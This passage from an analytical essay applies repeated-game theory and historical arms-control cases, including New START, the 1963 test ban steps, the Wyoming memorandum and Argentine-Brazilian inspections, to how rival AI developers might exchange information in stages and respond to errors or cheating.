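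A should be less forgiving if the exchange may end soon. With the standard payoffs and a continuation probability of *w*, the limit on forgiveness falls to 1 − 1/(3*w*). The limit is 63 percent at *w* = 0.9, 33 percent at *w* = 0.5, and zero at *w* = 1/3, where tit-for-tat itself only just works.

The formula makes cheating unprofitable for B, but it does not protect A if B cheats anyway. If B always withholds, A would still share two times in three and lose an average of 1.33*s* per step. If B also benefits from A's losses, as it might in a race, it would then have a reason to cheat. A would be safer if it treated the formula as an upper limit and stopped forgiving after a few refusals in a row.

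B must also be unable to predict which refusals A will forgive, so A would have to choose at random. A government would find that hard to justify to its legislature, but it could instead answer each refusal with an item worth two-thirds of the usual stake. This has the same average effect on a rival that keeps withholding.

### Making amends and waiting for a second refusal

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generosity with two other ways of handling mistakes. Under contrition, a side that refused by mistake accepts the other's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Under a strategy called Pavlov, a side changes its choice whenever the last one had a poor result. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better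 at restoring cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted.

Suppose B accidentally sends an empty file at step 3. A withholds at step 4. B knows the fault was its own, so it still shares at step 4, and both share at step 5. B gains 1.5*s* and A loses 2*s* at step 3, and they swap these outcomes at step 4.

Contrition works only if the side at fault knows about its mistake. In the earlier example, B had sent a genuine finding and had nothing to regret, while A did not know it had used the wrong test. If A had asked about the finding before retaliating, its engineers would probably have discovered the error within a day. Players in most of these games cannot talk, but real rivals can, so they should usually ask about a problem before using any of these remedies.

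A third remedy is tit-for-two-tats, in which A withholds only after B refuses twice in a row. If A misreads 1 percent of B's disclosures at random, it will misread both disclosures in a given pair only once in 10,000 times. However, a rival that works out the rule can withhold at every other step without facing retaliation. With the standard payoffs, that rival would gain 1.25*s* per step on average and A would lose 0.5*s*.

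### How people respond when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. Players knew how often this happened and learned when it had reversed one of their own moves, but they could not tell whether a partner's refusal to cooperate was deliberate. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. The table gives the results for games in which cooperating gave the partner four times what the player gave up.

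| Chance that the computer reverses a move | Cooperation overall | Kept cooperating after the partner's first refusal | Resumed cooperating after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Players became much more patient when a refusal might be an accident, and many said afterwards that they had given their partners the benefit of the doubt. At an error rate of 1 in 16, cooperation was as common as with no errors. At 1 in 8, cooperation declined despite this patience.

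Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people actually used. At the higher error rate, tit-for-two-tats would earn 29.7 points per game and tit-for-tat 29.0. A player who cooperated until the first defection and then never again would earn 24.0, and one who always defected would earn 21.0. Apart from never cooperating, the mistake that lost the most points was therefore giving up on cooperation after a single defection. Pavlov would earn only 25.4, and there was no sign that anyone used it. A strategy that defected once at the start and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any of these, but nobody seems to have found it.

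Always defecting, rather than being patient, earned the most in the version where cooperating gave the partner only one and a half times what the player gave up. In that version, a player who cooperated alone lost twice what mutual cooperation would have brought, as with the standard payoffs. The comparison isn't exact, because the reward for defecting was larger in the experiment. But it suggests that A can be patient over fault reports, where it loses little if B gives nothing back, and should be much stricter over training methods.

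A later team repeated the study successfully, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications.

### How far to cut the checks

So far, A has seen every move, though sometimes incorrectly. In a real exchange, checking disclosures takes staff and time, so A also has to decide how often to check. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as checking less often. This lets them measure trust separately from cooperation, because a side can cooperate while checking everything. They build on *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), which applied the same idea only to the prisoner's dilemma.

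In their model, 100 simulated players meet in pairs for repeated games and tend to copy others who earn more. Finding out whether a partner really cooperated has a price. Some players always cooperate, some always defect, and some play tit-for-tat and pay for a check in every round. Two further types make use of trust:

- **Trusting cooperators** start with tit-for-tat and check every round. In most runs, once they have seen three more cooperative moves than refusals, they check only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a refusal, they return to checking every round for the rest of the game.
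- **Exploiters** cooperate until their partner relaxes its checks, and then always defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting cooperators were the most successful type when each check took a moderate number of points from a player's score, even with exploiters present. Perret and colleagues found more cooperation with both trust-based types in the population than without them, at every deduction they tried. In a trust dilemma without errors, these types made little difference, because players who always cooperated did well without losing points to checks.

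Errors made reduced checking more useful. A tit-for-tat player notices every accidental refusal and retaliates, while a trusting cooperator overlooks most of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit was greatest when 2 to 3 percent of moves went wrong. With errors, reduced checking also increased cooperation in the trust dilemma.

The best rate of checking depended on the game. When Perret and colleagues cut the rate from 25 percent to 4 percent, cooperation rose in the trust dilemma and fell in the prisoner's dilemma. This is probably because a partner in a trust dilemma has little reason to cheat, so frequent checks mostly find accidents. Rivals that aren't sure which game they are in should therefore cut their checks cautiously.

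The standard payoffs give a rough minimum. Suppose B starts withholding once A has relaxed its checks, and A stops sharing as soon as a check exposes this. B expects 1.5*s*/(1 − *w*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that A checks a given step. Honest sharing would bring *s*/(1 − *w*). Cheating therefore does not pay if

*p* ≥ (1 − *w*)/(2*w*).

| Continuation probability *w* | Lowest rate of checking at which cheating does not pay | A's expected loss if B cheats anyway |
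|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 2.7*s* |
| 2/3 | 25% | 4*s* |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 13*s* |
| 0.98 | 1% | 67*s* |

The last column shows why A should not cut its checks to the minimum. In a long exchange, B has so much to lose that a few checks should deter it from cheating, but if they don't, A may go on sharing for a long time before it notices. The calculation also assumes equal stakes. When stakes rise, an exploiter can wait for a more valuable item before cheating, so A should check every item that is more valuable than any before it and reduce checks only on routine items. The remaining checks must be random, and A should not tell B how many good answers it takes before A checks less often.

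Cutting checks to zero is dangerous even after years of good answers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model of AI users and developers. When checks took few resources, users kept making them and developers settled on safe systems. When checks took a moderate amount, users stopped checking, developers cut safety, users started checking again, and the cycle repeated. When checks took a lot, the model ended with unsafe systems that nobody used. In this model, safe and widely used systems last only if the penalty for an unsafe system is greater than the cost of making it safe.

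The model by Perret and colleagues includes no way to regain trust. Real rivals can do better by going back to full checks for a fixed number of items, such as the next ten, and relaxing the checks again if all ten are sound.

### New START and reciprocity in reverse

The collapse of the data exchange under New START shows what can happen when retaliation does not work. The treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Twice a year, they exchanged detailed databases of their forces, and between exchanges they reported changes such as a missile moving into storage. Inspectors could also visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

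The two sides paused inspections by agreement in 2020 because of the pandemic. The rest of the exchange then broke down as follows:

| Date | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Refuses an American inspection | Says it is still ready to receive Russian inspectors |
| 28 February 2023 | Gives notice that it is suspending the treaty, and stops sending all the data and notifications the treaty requires | Continues to send notifications |
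| March 2023 | Rejects an emergency meeting and says it will not send its data update | Proposes the meeting and offers to keep exchanging data, then withholds its own update |
| May 2023 | | Publishes its overall totals, a small part of the withheld data |
| 1 June 2023 | | Stops treaty notifications, revokes Russian inspectors' visas and withholds missile-test data |

Fortune (2023) reported that in March an American spokesman said his government was withholding its data to encourage Russia to comply again. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States told Russia about its measures in advance, made them reversible and promised to undo them if Russia returned to the treaty. It also kept sending notices of missile launches and major exercises, which separate agreements from 1988 and 1989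 require.

This was a careful version of tit-for-tat, but it failed. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that an American official said on 2 June that Russia had "refused to change their current course". It most likely failed because Russia's motive lay outside the exchange. President Vladimir Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and France and the United Kingdom to join arms control talks. Russia evidently cared more about putting pressure on Washington over the war than about losing American data.

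Russia said throughout that it would stay within the treaty's limits, but the United States became less able to check. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It also says that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise but declined to discuss the American concerns. Full data and inspections would have reduced the doubt but not removed it, according to the report.

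In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. His offer did not include verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but apparently never gave a formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a new, "modernized" one. Six days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian officials said they would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. American officials wanted talks that included China, which refused to take part for the time being.

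Later that month there were still no legally binding limits and no active negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that both sides will now plan for the worst case. Both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry, though the Federation considers this highly unlikely. The promise of mutual restraint may still hold, but neither side has the treaty's data or inspections to check that the other is keeping it.

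AI rivals should expect disputes unrelated to AI to interrupt their exchanges sometimes. In 2024, China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Withholding AI information in response would probably not settle such a dispute. It would be better to put accident warnings in a separate agreement from the start, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile launch notices, so that the warnings can continue when other exchanges stop.

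### Telling error, delay and deceit apart

A single missing answer is usually weak evidence of cheating. Suppose A thinks there is a 2 percent chance that B has begun to withhold everything, and that an honest answer goes missing 5 percent of the time. The chance that B is withholding rises to 29 percent after one missing answer and 89 percent after two in a row. This supports waiting for a second missing answer, but only if honest answers go missing independently. An election or a new approval process can hold up ten answers in a row, so repeated silence may have a single innocent cause.

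Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, tell accidents from deliberate acts by looking for regular patterns in the other player's behaviour. A single departure from a consistent pattern is probably an accident, while a repeated one suggests that the player has changed its strategy. Rivals can make departures easier to spot by exchanging information on fixed dates and in a fixed format.

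The following signs should help, although none is conclusive:

| | Error | Bureaucratic delay | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A asks | B reports the fault itself or hasn't noticed it | B warns that the answer will be late | B says nothing, or insists that the answer is complete |
| When A asks | B corrects the fault quickly and lets A check again | B says whose approval it needs and gives a new date | B changes its explanation, or refuses checks that it used to accept |
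| Where the faults fall | In no particular place, and some of them harm B | Across all items, including trivial ones | Mostly where they help B, and where the stakes are highest |
| Outside evidence | Agrees with the corrected answer | Agrees with the late answer | Contradicts B even after a correction |

If B refuses to allow checks, A should interpret this with particular care, because B may be protecting a real secret. A can offer another way to check the same claim, such as a test by a third party. If B rejects every method, including ones that would reveal nothing beyond the claim itself, deceit becomes much more likely.

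### Responses from a query to a halt

A should start with the mildest response that fits the evidence and escalate only if that fails. Before the first disclosure, the rivals should agree on the order of responses and a deadline for each stage. Otherwise, one side may mistake an ordinary pause for a hostile act.

1. **Query.** If an answer is late, thin or apparently wrong, A asks about it privately, says exactly what is missing and sets a date. A also repeats its own check, in case the mistake is A's.
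2. **Correct.** If B admits an error, it sends the right information and then its next item without waiting for A. If the error was A's, A does the same. Neither side retaliates.
3. **Hold.** If B misses the new date but gives a credible reason, A keeps the stake where it is. If the answer was thin, A's next item is worth about as much as B's was.
4. **Step down.** After a second unexplained failure, A returns to smaller items and checks all of B's answers.
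5. **Withhold.** If B still gives nothing, A withholds something of similar value. It tells B beforehand, and says what B must do to end the measure.
6. **Halt.** If A has strong evidence that B lied about something important, or has used a disclosure to do harm, A stops at once, without going through the earlier stages. It fixes any weakness it has revealed, and keeps only the contact points and urgent accident warnings.

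B can reopen a halted exchange by correcting the false answer, letting A check the correction, and disclosing something before A does. A can then reply with an item small enough that losing it would do little harm, but should not move faster because of the good answers B gave before the lie.

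## What happened when states exchanged information in stages

Rival governments have tried to build trust step by step since the 1950s, and several attempts left good records of who did what and when. But nobody can observe how the same rivalries would have gone without the disclosures. Governments also tend to share information when they already want better relations, so an exchange that came before relations improved did not necessarily cause the improvement.

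### Early offers that led nowhere

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes a failed attempt to begin with a very large step. On 21 July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft fly over their territory, so that each side could see that the other was not preparing for war. The Soviet Union rejected this "Open Skies" plan two weeks later. The plan treated both countries alike, but the Soviet Union, as a closed society, had far more to reveal.

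The United States soon got much of the same view from satellites. *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) explains that the Soviet Union could hardly complain, because its own first satellite had passed over other countries in 1957. The Soviet government came to tolerate a degree of openness that it had refused to grant, and neither side attacked the other's satellites. Treaties of 1967 and 1972 later turned this restraint into law.

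A state may discount even a large concession if it can see another motive for it. Between 1953 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration called the cuts propaganda, arguing that economic problems had forced them and that troop numbers mattered little in the nuclear age. Khrushchev made this easy to believe by boasting about his missiles and telling the West that communism would bury it.

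The two governments did better with nuclear tests, for a time. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, on condition that the other nuclear powers followed, and the United States stopped in November. Both said they wanted to help negotiations on a permanent ban, but the talks failed over inspections. In 1961, after a dispute over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing and cited French tests as its justification. Kennedy soon resumed American tests too. France had never been part of the arrangement, so its tests show how a third party can give one side a reason, or an excuse, to leave.

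### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

The best-known series of reciprocal steps began after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. They settled the crisis partly through an unwritten deal in which the United States would withdraw its missiles from Turkey after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its own from Cuba, as long as Moscow kept the deal secret. After talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed again over inspections, Kennedy tried a public step.

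| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 June 1963 | In a speech at American University, Kennedy halts American tests in the atmosphere for as long as the Soviet Union does not test there |
| 15 June | Khrushchev orders a halt to the production of strategic bombers |
| About 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a hotline |
| Late July | Negotiators complete the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allows only underground tests |
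| The following months | Both sides announce cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, and withdraw some troops from Germany |
| October 1964 to 1965 | Khrushchev loses power, the United States escalates the war in Vietnam, and the steps come to an end |

The troop withdrawals involved about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American soldiers, according to Bunn and Holloway. Russia Matters notes that the two sides did not negotiate these later cuts in detail.

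The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and saw it as support for the psychological theory behind GRIT. In a passage quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, he explained why it slowed down. By autumn the Kennedy administration thought public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer initiatives of its own. Washington had to answer them or damage the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process.

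An exchange can stall because the other side cooperates more than the government that opened it is willing to match. The models in earlier sections leave this out, since their players have no allies or voters to worry about. Before opening an exchange, a government should decide how many cooperative responses it is prepared to match.

Etzioni seems to have dated the end too early. Matthew Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, points out that Etzioni missed further initiatives under President Johnson. Some of these appear in the work of Bunn's father, George, who co-wrote *Arms Control without Treaties?*

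There are also good reasons to doubt that the episode tested GRIT at all:

- **The offer was conditional.** Kennedy would test again if the Soviet Union did, whereas Osgood wanted the initiator to continue for a while without an answer.
- **Kennedy may not have had a plan.** McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said that he himself had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had no steps in mind beyond the speech. Matthew Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Both could be right, but knowing a book is not the same as following it.
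- **Neither side gave up much.** The treaty allowed underground tests to continue, and the other gestures left both sides free to change course later.

Other motives could explain the result. Khrushchev had insisted for five years on a ban that covered every kind of test, then backed down. An article in The New York Review of Books attributes this change to the same pressures that had led him to put missiles in Cuba. Wang (2020) describes the historian Gordon Chang's argument that Kennedy pursued the test ban partly to divide the Soviet Union from China, though later historians have revised this view. The Cuban missile crisis had also recently frightened both leaders badly.

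The speed of the Soviet response suggests that the speech made some difference. But the two governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the speech probably helped them accept an existing option. Agreement was also easier because the treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which had caused the argument over inspections, so the governments avoided the problem of checking without solving it.

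Most of the steps in the series were acts of restraint, and the hotline was the main step towards sharing information. The series is therefore better evidence about reciprocity in general than about exchanging secrets.

### When a conditional offer works best

George Bunn and Holloway compared the 1963 steps with other Cold War initiatives and concluded that conditional offers, in which the initiator states both what it will do and what it wants in return, had the best record. Most of the steps that drew a response also followed some discussion between the two sides. This supports Bidgood and Revill's advice to raise an initiative privately first, and counts against Osgood's preference for surprise.

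One case supports Osgood's advice to persist. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, but the Reagan administration continued its own programme. Mikhail Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt in 1985 and asked the United States to join it, but the administration tested a weapon that year. In 1986 Congress cut off money for tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union also refrained, and it kept some form of this restriction until 1995. The United States had taken three years to reciprocate, and did so through Congress rather than the administration. If the Soviet Union had followed tit-for-tat, it would not have waited that long.

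### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, a disagreement over verification held up ratification. The American government wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it does this shows how large the explosion was. The Soviet Union preferred to estimate the size from seismic waves, which inspectors can record from far away.

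The two governments agreed at the Washington summit in December 1987 to try the methods on real explosions, and they signed the detailed terms in Moscow the following May. In July the US Air Force prepared 130,000 pounds of measuring equipment for shipment to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, according to captions in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* record. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American and Soviet teams were present at both with their own instruments.

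This arrangement solved several of the problems discussed earlier. Neither side had to accept the other's figure, because both measured the same explosion. Each side hosted once and visited once within a month, so neither stayed ahead for long. The visitors learned the size of one explosion and how well each method worked, without needing the bomb's design. The network-tap project suggested earlier for AI rivals could follow the same pattern.

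On the day of the second test, the White House announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). This was a quick judgment from the government that had proposed the method, but the two sides later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they had signed it.

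Better relations clearly helped. At the same summit in December 1987, the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Bunn and Holloway think relations were less tense by the end of 1988 than at any time since the Second World War. If the Soviet government had still feared the United States as much as it did in 1983, it would hardly have let American scientists bring tons of equipment to its test site.

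Still, good relations alone could not show which method gave the right answer. The experiment addressed the exact technical dispute that was blocking the treaty, so it is easier to see how disclosure led to the result here than in 1963. It also gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first chance to work together. Its success was limited to making one existing treaty easier to verify, and it did not end nuclear testing.

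### The Wyoming memorandum on chemical weapons

The closest historical match to a staged exchange began on 23 September 1989 in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The American Secretary of State, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memorandum in which they agreed to exchange data on chemical weapons and check it through visits. The two countries held huge stocks of these weapons and were negotiating a worldwide ban. An American government fact sheet, *U.S.-Russian Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding on Chemical Weapons* (1996), describes two phases:

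| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Data | General information on chemical weapons capabilities | Detailed information |
| Access | Visits to military and civilian sites that the host chose | Five inspections by each side, at sites that the visitor chose from the host's list |
| Timing | Complete by February 1991 | New terms in January 1994, data exchange complete in June 1994 |

The second phase revealed more because the data were more detailed and the host no longer decided what the visitor would see. Each side had two routine inspections, two challenge inspections and one trial challenge inspection. The two governments could also meet to ask about anything unclear in the data.

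The delay between the phases lasted almost three years, during which the Soviet Union broke up and Russia took over the arrangement. In an AI exchange, several generations of models would become outdated during a delay that long.

The wider results looked good. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. A month later, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, cancelled tests of a new chemical weapon and withdrew a request for $140 million in production funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban with its own inspectors, came into force in April 1997. Inspections under the memorandum had given the convention's planners practical experience.

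But the two governments made the June 1990 agreement before the first phase had ended, and long before either had inspected a site of its own choosing, so the data exchange cannot have convinced them to make it. Probably both had already decided that they could do without most of these weapons, and used the exchange to work out how to prove that they were giving them up.

The exchange was also poor at revealing what a side had left out. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly described a secret Soviet programme to develop new nerve agents, now known as Novichok. American officials came to doubt that Moscow's declarations were complete, and later US governments repeated that doubt. Russia finished destroying the chemical weapons it had declared in 2017. The following year, someone used a Novichok agent to poison a former Russian intelligence officer in England. Britain blamed the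 Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Even the challenge inspections could not have settled the matter, because visitors could choose only from sites the host had declared. One insider revealed what the formal exchange had missed, which is a good argument for including whistleblowers in any system of checks.

### From overflights to inspections in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil began with less to fear from each other than the superpowers did, since neither had nuclear weapons. But both had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both were developing technology that could have helped them make a bomb, and each suspected the other. They had also quarrelled for years over dams on shared rivers.

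In May 1980, a few months after Argentina and Brazil settled their dispute over the dams, their military governments signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. The two countries remained suspicious of each other long afterward. Documents at the Wilson Center show that on 10 October 1985 a Brazilian Air Force plane twice flew over Pilcaniyeu, an Argentine uranium enrichment plant that international inspectors could not visit.

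A month later the countries' new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil, held their first summit. Alfonsín invited Sarney to visit Pilcaniyeu (Americas Quarterly, 2015). Sarney was then expected to reciprocate, and Alfonsín later visited Aramar, a Brazilian nuclear site. Scientists and technicians from the two countries also began visiting each other's installations.

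The invitation was a good first disclosure because Brazil already knew where the plant was and badly wanted to know what went on inside. It was worth far more to Brazil than another declaration of friendship. A presidential tour is a weak check, since the host can prepare for it and a president is unlikely to notice missing uranium. But the tour made it easier for specialists to visit later and look more closely.

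The arrangements became more formal over the next few years. Nuclear Engineering International lists joint declarations in November 1988 and July 1990, in which the two governments mostly reaffirmed what they were already doing. In November 1990 they set up a common system to account for nuclear material and began reciprocal inspections. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the system. Under this system, Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and vice versa. The two governments also agreed not to test, use or make nuclear weapons.

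A study from the LSE finds that cooperation and greater openness between the two countries began under their military governments. Democracy therefore cannot have started the process, though it may explain why the process went so much further after 1985. The two foreign ministers gave democracy more credit in a 2016 statement on the Brazilian government's website, which describes the return to civilian rule as the start of a radical change in how the countries saw each other.

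Outside pressure is another possible explanation. Other countries worried about Argentina's and Brazil's nuclear programmes, and both states thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair. By inspecting each other, they could reassure the rest of the world while keeping their technology and staying outside the treaty for the time being, which neither could have done alone.

Even so, a settled border dispute and a cooperation agreement had not removed the suspicion, as Brazil was still spying on the plant with overflights five years after the agreement. The visits and inspections probably helped to reduce the suspicion that remained, although nobody can say by how much.

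### India and Pakistan's annual lists

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, each tells the other which sites the agreement covers. They first exchanged lists in 1992 and did so for the 35th year in a row in 2026, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026). The two foreign ministries hand over their lists at the same time, Pakistan's to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad and India's to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

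The exchange continued after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, through a war in 1999, and after four days of fighting in May 2025. Both sides hand over their lists at the same time, so neither has to go first, and the fixed date makes a missed exchange easy to notice. The annual lists also reveal little that satellites and spies could not find, so neither government gains much by stopping.

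For the same reasons, the lists have built little trust. The agreement does not allow either side to inspect the other's sites, and neither publishes its list, so outsiders cannot judge whether the lists are complete. An honest list one year does not entitle either side to learn more the next, and the stake has stayed at its first level for 35 steps.

Meanwhile, both nuclear programmes have continued. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that India's arsenal grew from 180 to 190 warheads in a year and that India may have deployed 12 of them, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). SIPRI also expects that Pakistan's arsenal may grow over the coming decade.

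The fighting in 2025 tested the promise behind the lists. According to SIPRI's account in the Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026), India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, although both sides also took steps to avoid escalation. Some people speculated that India had attacked a nuclear facility in the Kirana Hills. General Anil Chauhan, India's former top military officer, denied in August 2026 that it was a target. In The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026), he says a munition searching for radars nearby may have hit the site by accident after failing to find one.

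If that is right, the case is an example of noise, an accident that looks exactly like a broken promise. It doesn't show that the agreement restrained India, which had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear site anyway. But the list may help an attacker that wants to spare such sites know where they are, even if it doesn't improve wider relations.

### What the statistics show about reciprocity

Case studies can mislead because historians tend to choose memorable ones. Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, looked instead at the whole record of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. They used three sets of events data, in which researchers score each reported act of one state towards another by how friendly or hostile it was.

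Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how far each country's behaviour depends on what all the countries did before. In a simplified version with two countries,

*A*ₜ = *k* + *bA*ₜ₋₁ + *cB*ₜ₋₁.

Here *A*ₜ is how cooperatively country A treats country B in period *t*, *B*ₜ₋₁ is how cooperatively B treated A in the period before, and *k* is a constant. The number *b* measures inertia, or how far A continues as before, and *c* measures reciprocity. If *c* is positive, A answers friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. If *c* is negative, A becomes friendlier when B is hostile, as supporters of a tough line might hope.

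Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3 for both countries and that each period is a month. If B makes a single gesture worth 10 points, A is 3 points friendlier than it would otherwise have been in each of the next two months, and the effect then fades almost to nothing within a year. If B makes a new gesture of the same size every month, A ends up almost 19 points friendlier, because the inertia that makes a single gesture easy to forget also lets the effects of repeated gestures add up.

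*Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) summarises Goldstein and Freeman's findings. All three countries showed both inertia and reciprocity, and none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union overall, but it became less consistent over time while the Soviet Union became more so. Third parties affected one relationship. When the United States got on better with both the Soviet Union and China, those two became more hostile to each other. Cooperation grew over the four decades in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

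Bunn and Holloway conclude that GRIT did much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because one friendly act without a request for a response was too little to overcome the inertia of a rival's bureaucracy. GRIT's success seems to conflict with their finding that conditional offers worked best, but in both approaches the initiator makes clear that it wants a response, whereas plain tit-for-tat leaves the rival to work that out.

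Other researchers studied much the same history and disagreed. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward, also in 1990, found no short-term reciprocity between the three powers. In their analysis, each country mostly continued its own past behaviour, and relations drifted back to a long-term level after a crisis or a friendly gesture. Crescenzi and colleagues reproduce a table of earlier studies of these powers. About a third of the studies found general reciprocity, a third found it in only some states, and a third found none. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, attribute some of the confusion to errors in measurement and model design, and to the neglect of China.

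An earlier study by Ward found that the superpowers answered hostile acts more routinely than cooperative ones, and that remembered cooperation influenced their later behaviour less than remembered hostility. A disclosure that builds trust may therefore need to be repeated more often than one that damages it to have the same effect.

Better statistics cannot remove some limits of the data. Events data come from public reports, so they would have missed the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey and would miss most confidential exchanges between AI rivals. They also mix trade, speeches and military moves, whereas a staged exchange concerns one kind of act. If A's friendliness regularly follows B's, both may be responding to something else, such as a new leader or a common enemy.

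Goldstein and Freeman were also too hopeful in concluding that the great powers had crossed a threshold and would not return to major hostility. The breakdown of the New START data exchange is one of many signs that they were wrong.

Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, applied the same method to 12 pairs of states and other parties. Reciprocity was common, including in nearly all the pairs with lasting conflicts, but it did not predict whether relations would improve in the long run. Regional states that did become more cooperative had reciprocated each other's behaviour, responded to what the United States did, or both. Reciprocity was thus part of how relations improved, but two enemies can also reciprocate each other's behaviour for decades without their relations improving.

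### Why some exchanges grew

The exchanges that grew had a next step in view from the beginning, and a way to check it:

| Exchange | How each side could check | What it was meant to lead to | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test halt, 1958–61 | From a distance, with no agreement on inspections | A complete test ban | Collapsed |
| Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963–64 | From a distance, or not at all | A test ban, then nothing definite | Quick treaty, further cuts, then a halt |
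| Joint Verification Experiment | Its own instruments at the other's site | Ratification of the 1974 treaty | Treaty in force in 1990 |
| Wyoming memorandum | Visits, then inspections of declared sites | A worldwide ban | Ban in force in 1997, with lasting doubts about omissions |
| Argentina and Brazil | Visits, then regular inspections | At first nothing definite, later a joint system | Joint agency in 1991 |
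| India and Pakistan | No agreed means | Nothing beyond the lists | The same exchange every year |

Argentina and Brazil are a partial exception, because nobody in 1985 seems to have planned a joint agency. But each step gave specialists more access than the last, so the exchange could grow without a planned endpoint. The lists that India and Pakistan exchange each January fully serve their limited purpose and leave nothing for a next step to build on.

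The other clear difference is that Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear-armed neighbour to worry about, whereas India has to consider China as well as Pakistan. SIPRI says that India is increasingly developing weapons that can reach targets throughout China. India could therefore not promise Pakistan much restraint even if it trusted Pakistan completely. Two AI developers would have the same difficulty if a third was close behind them and had not joined the exchange.

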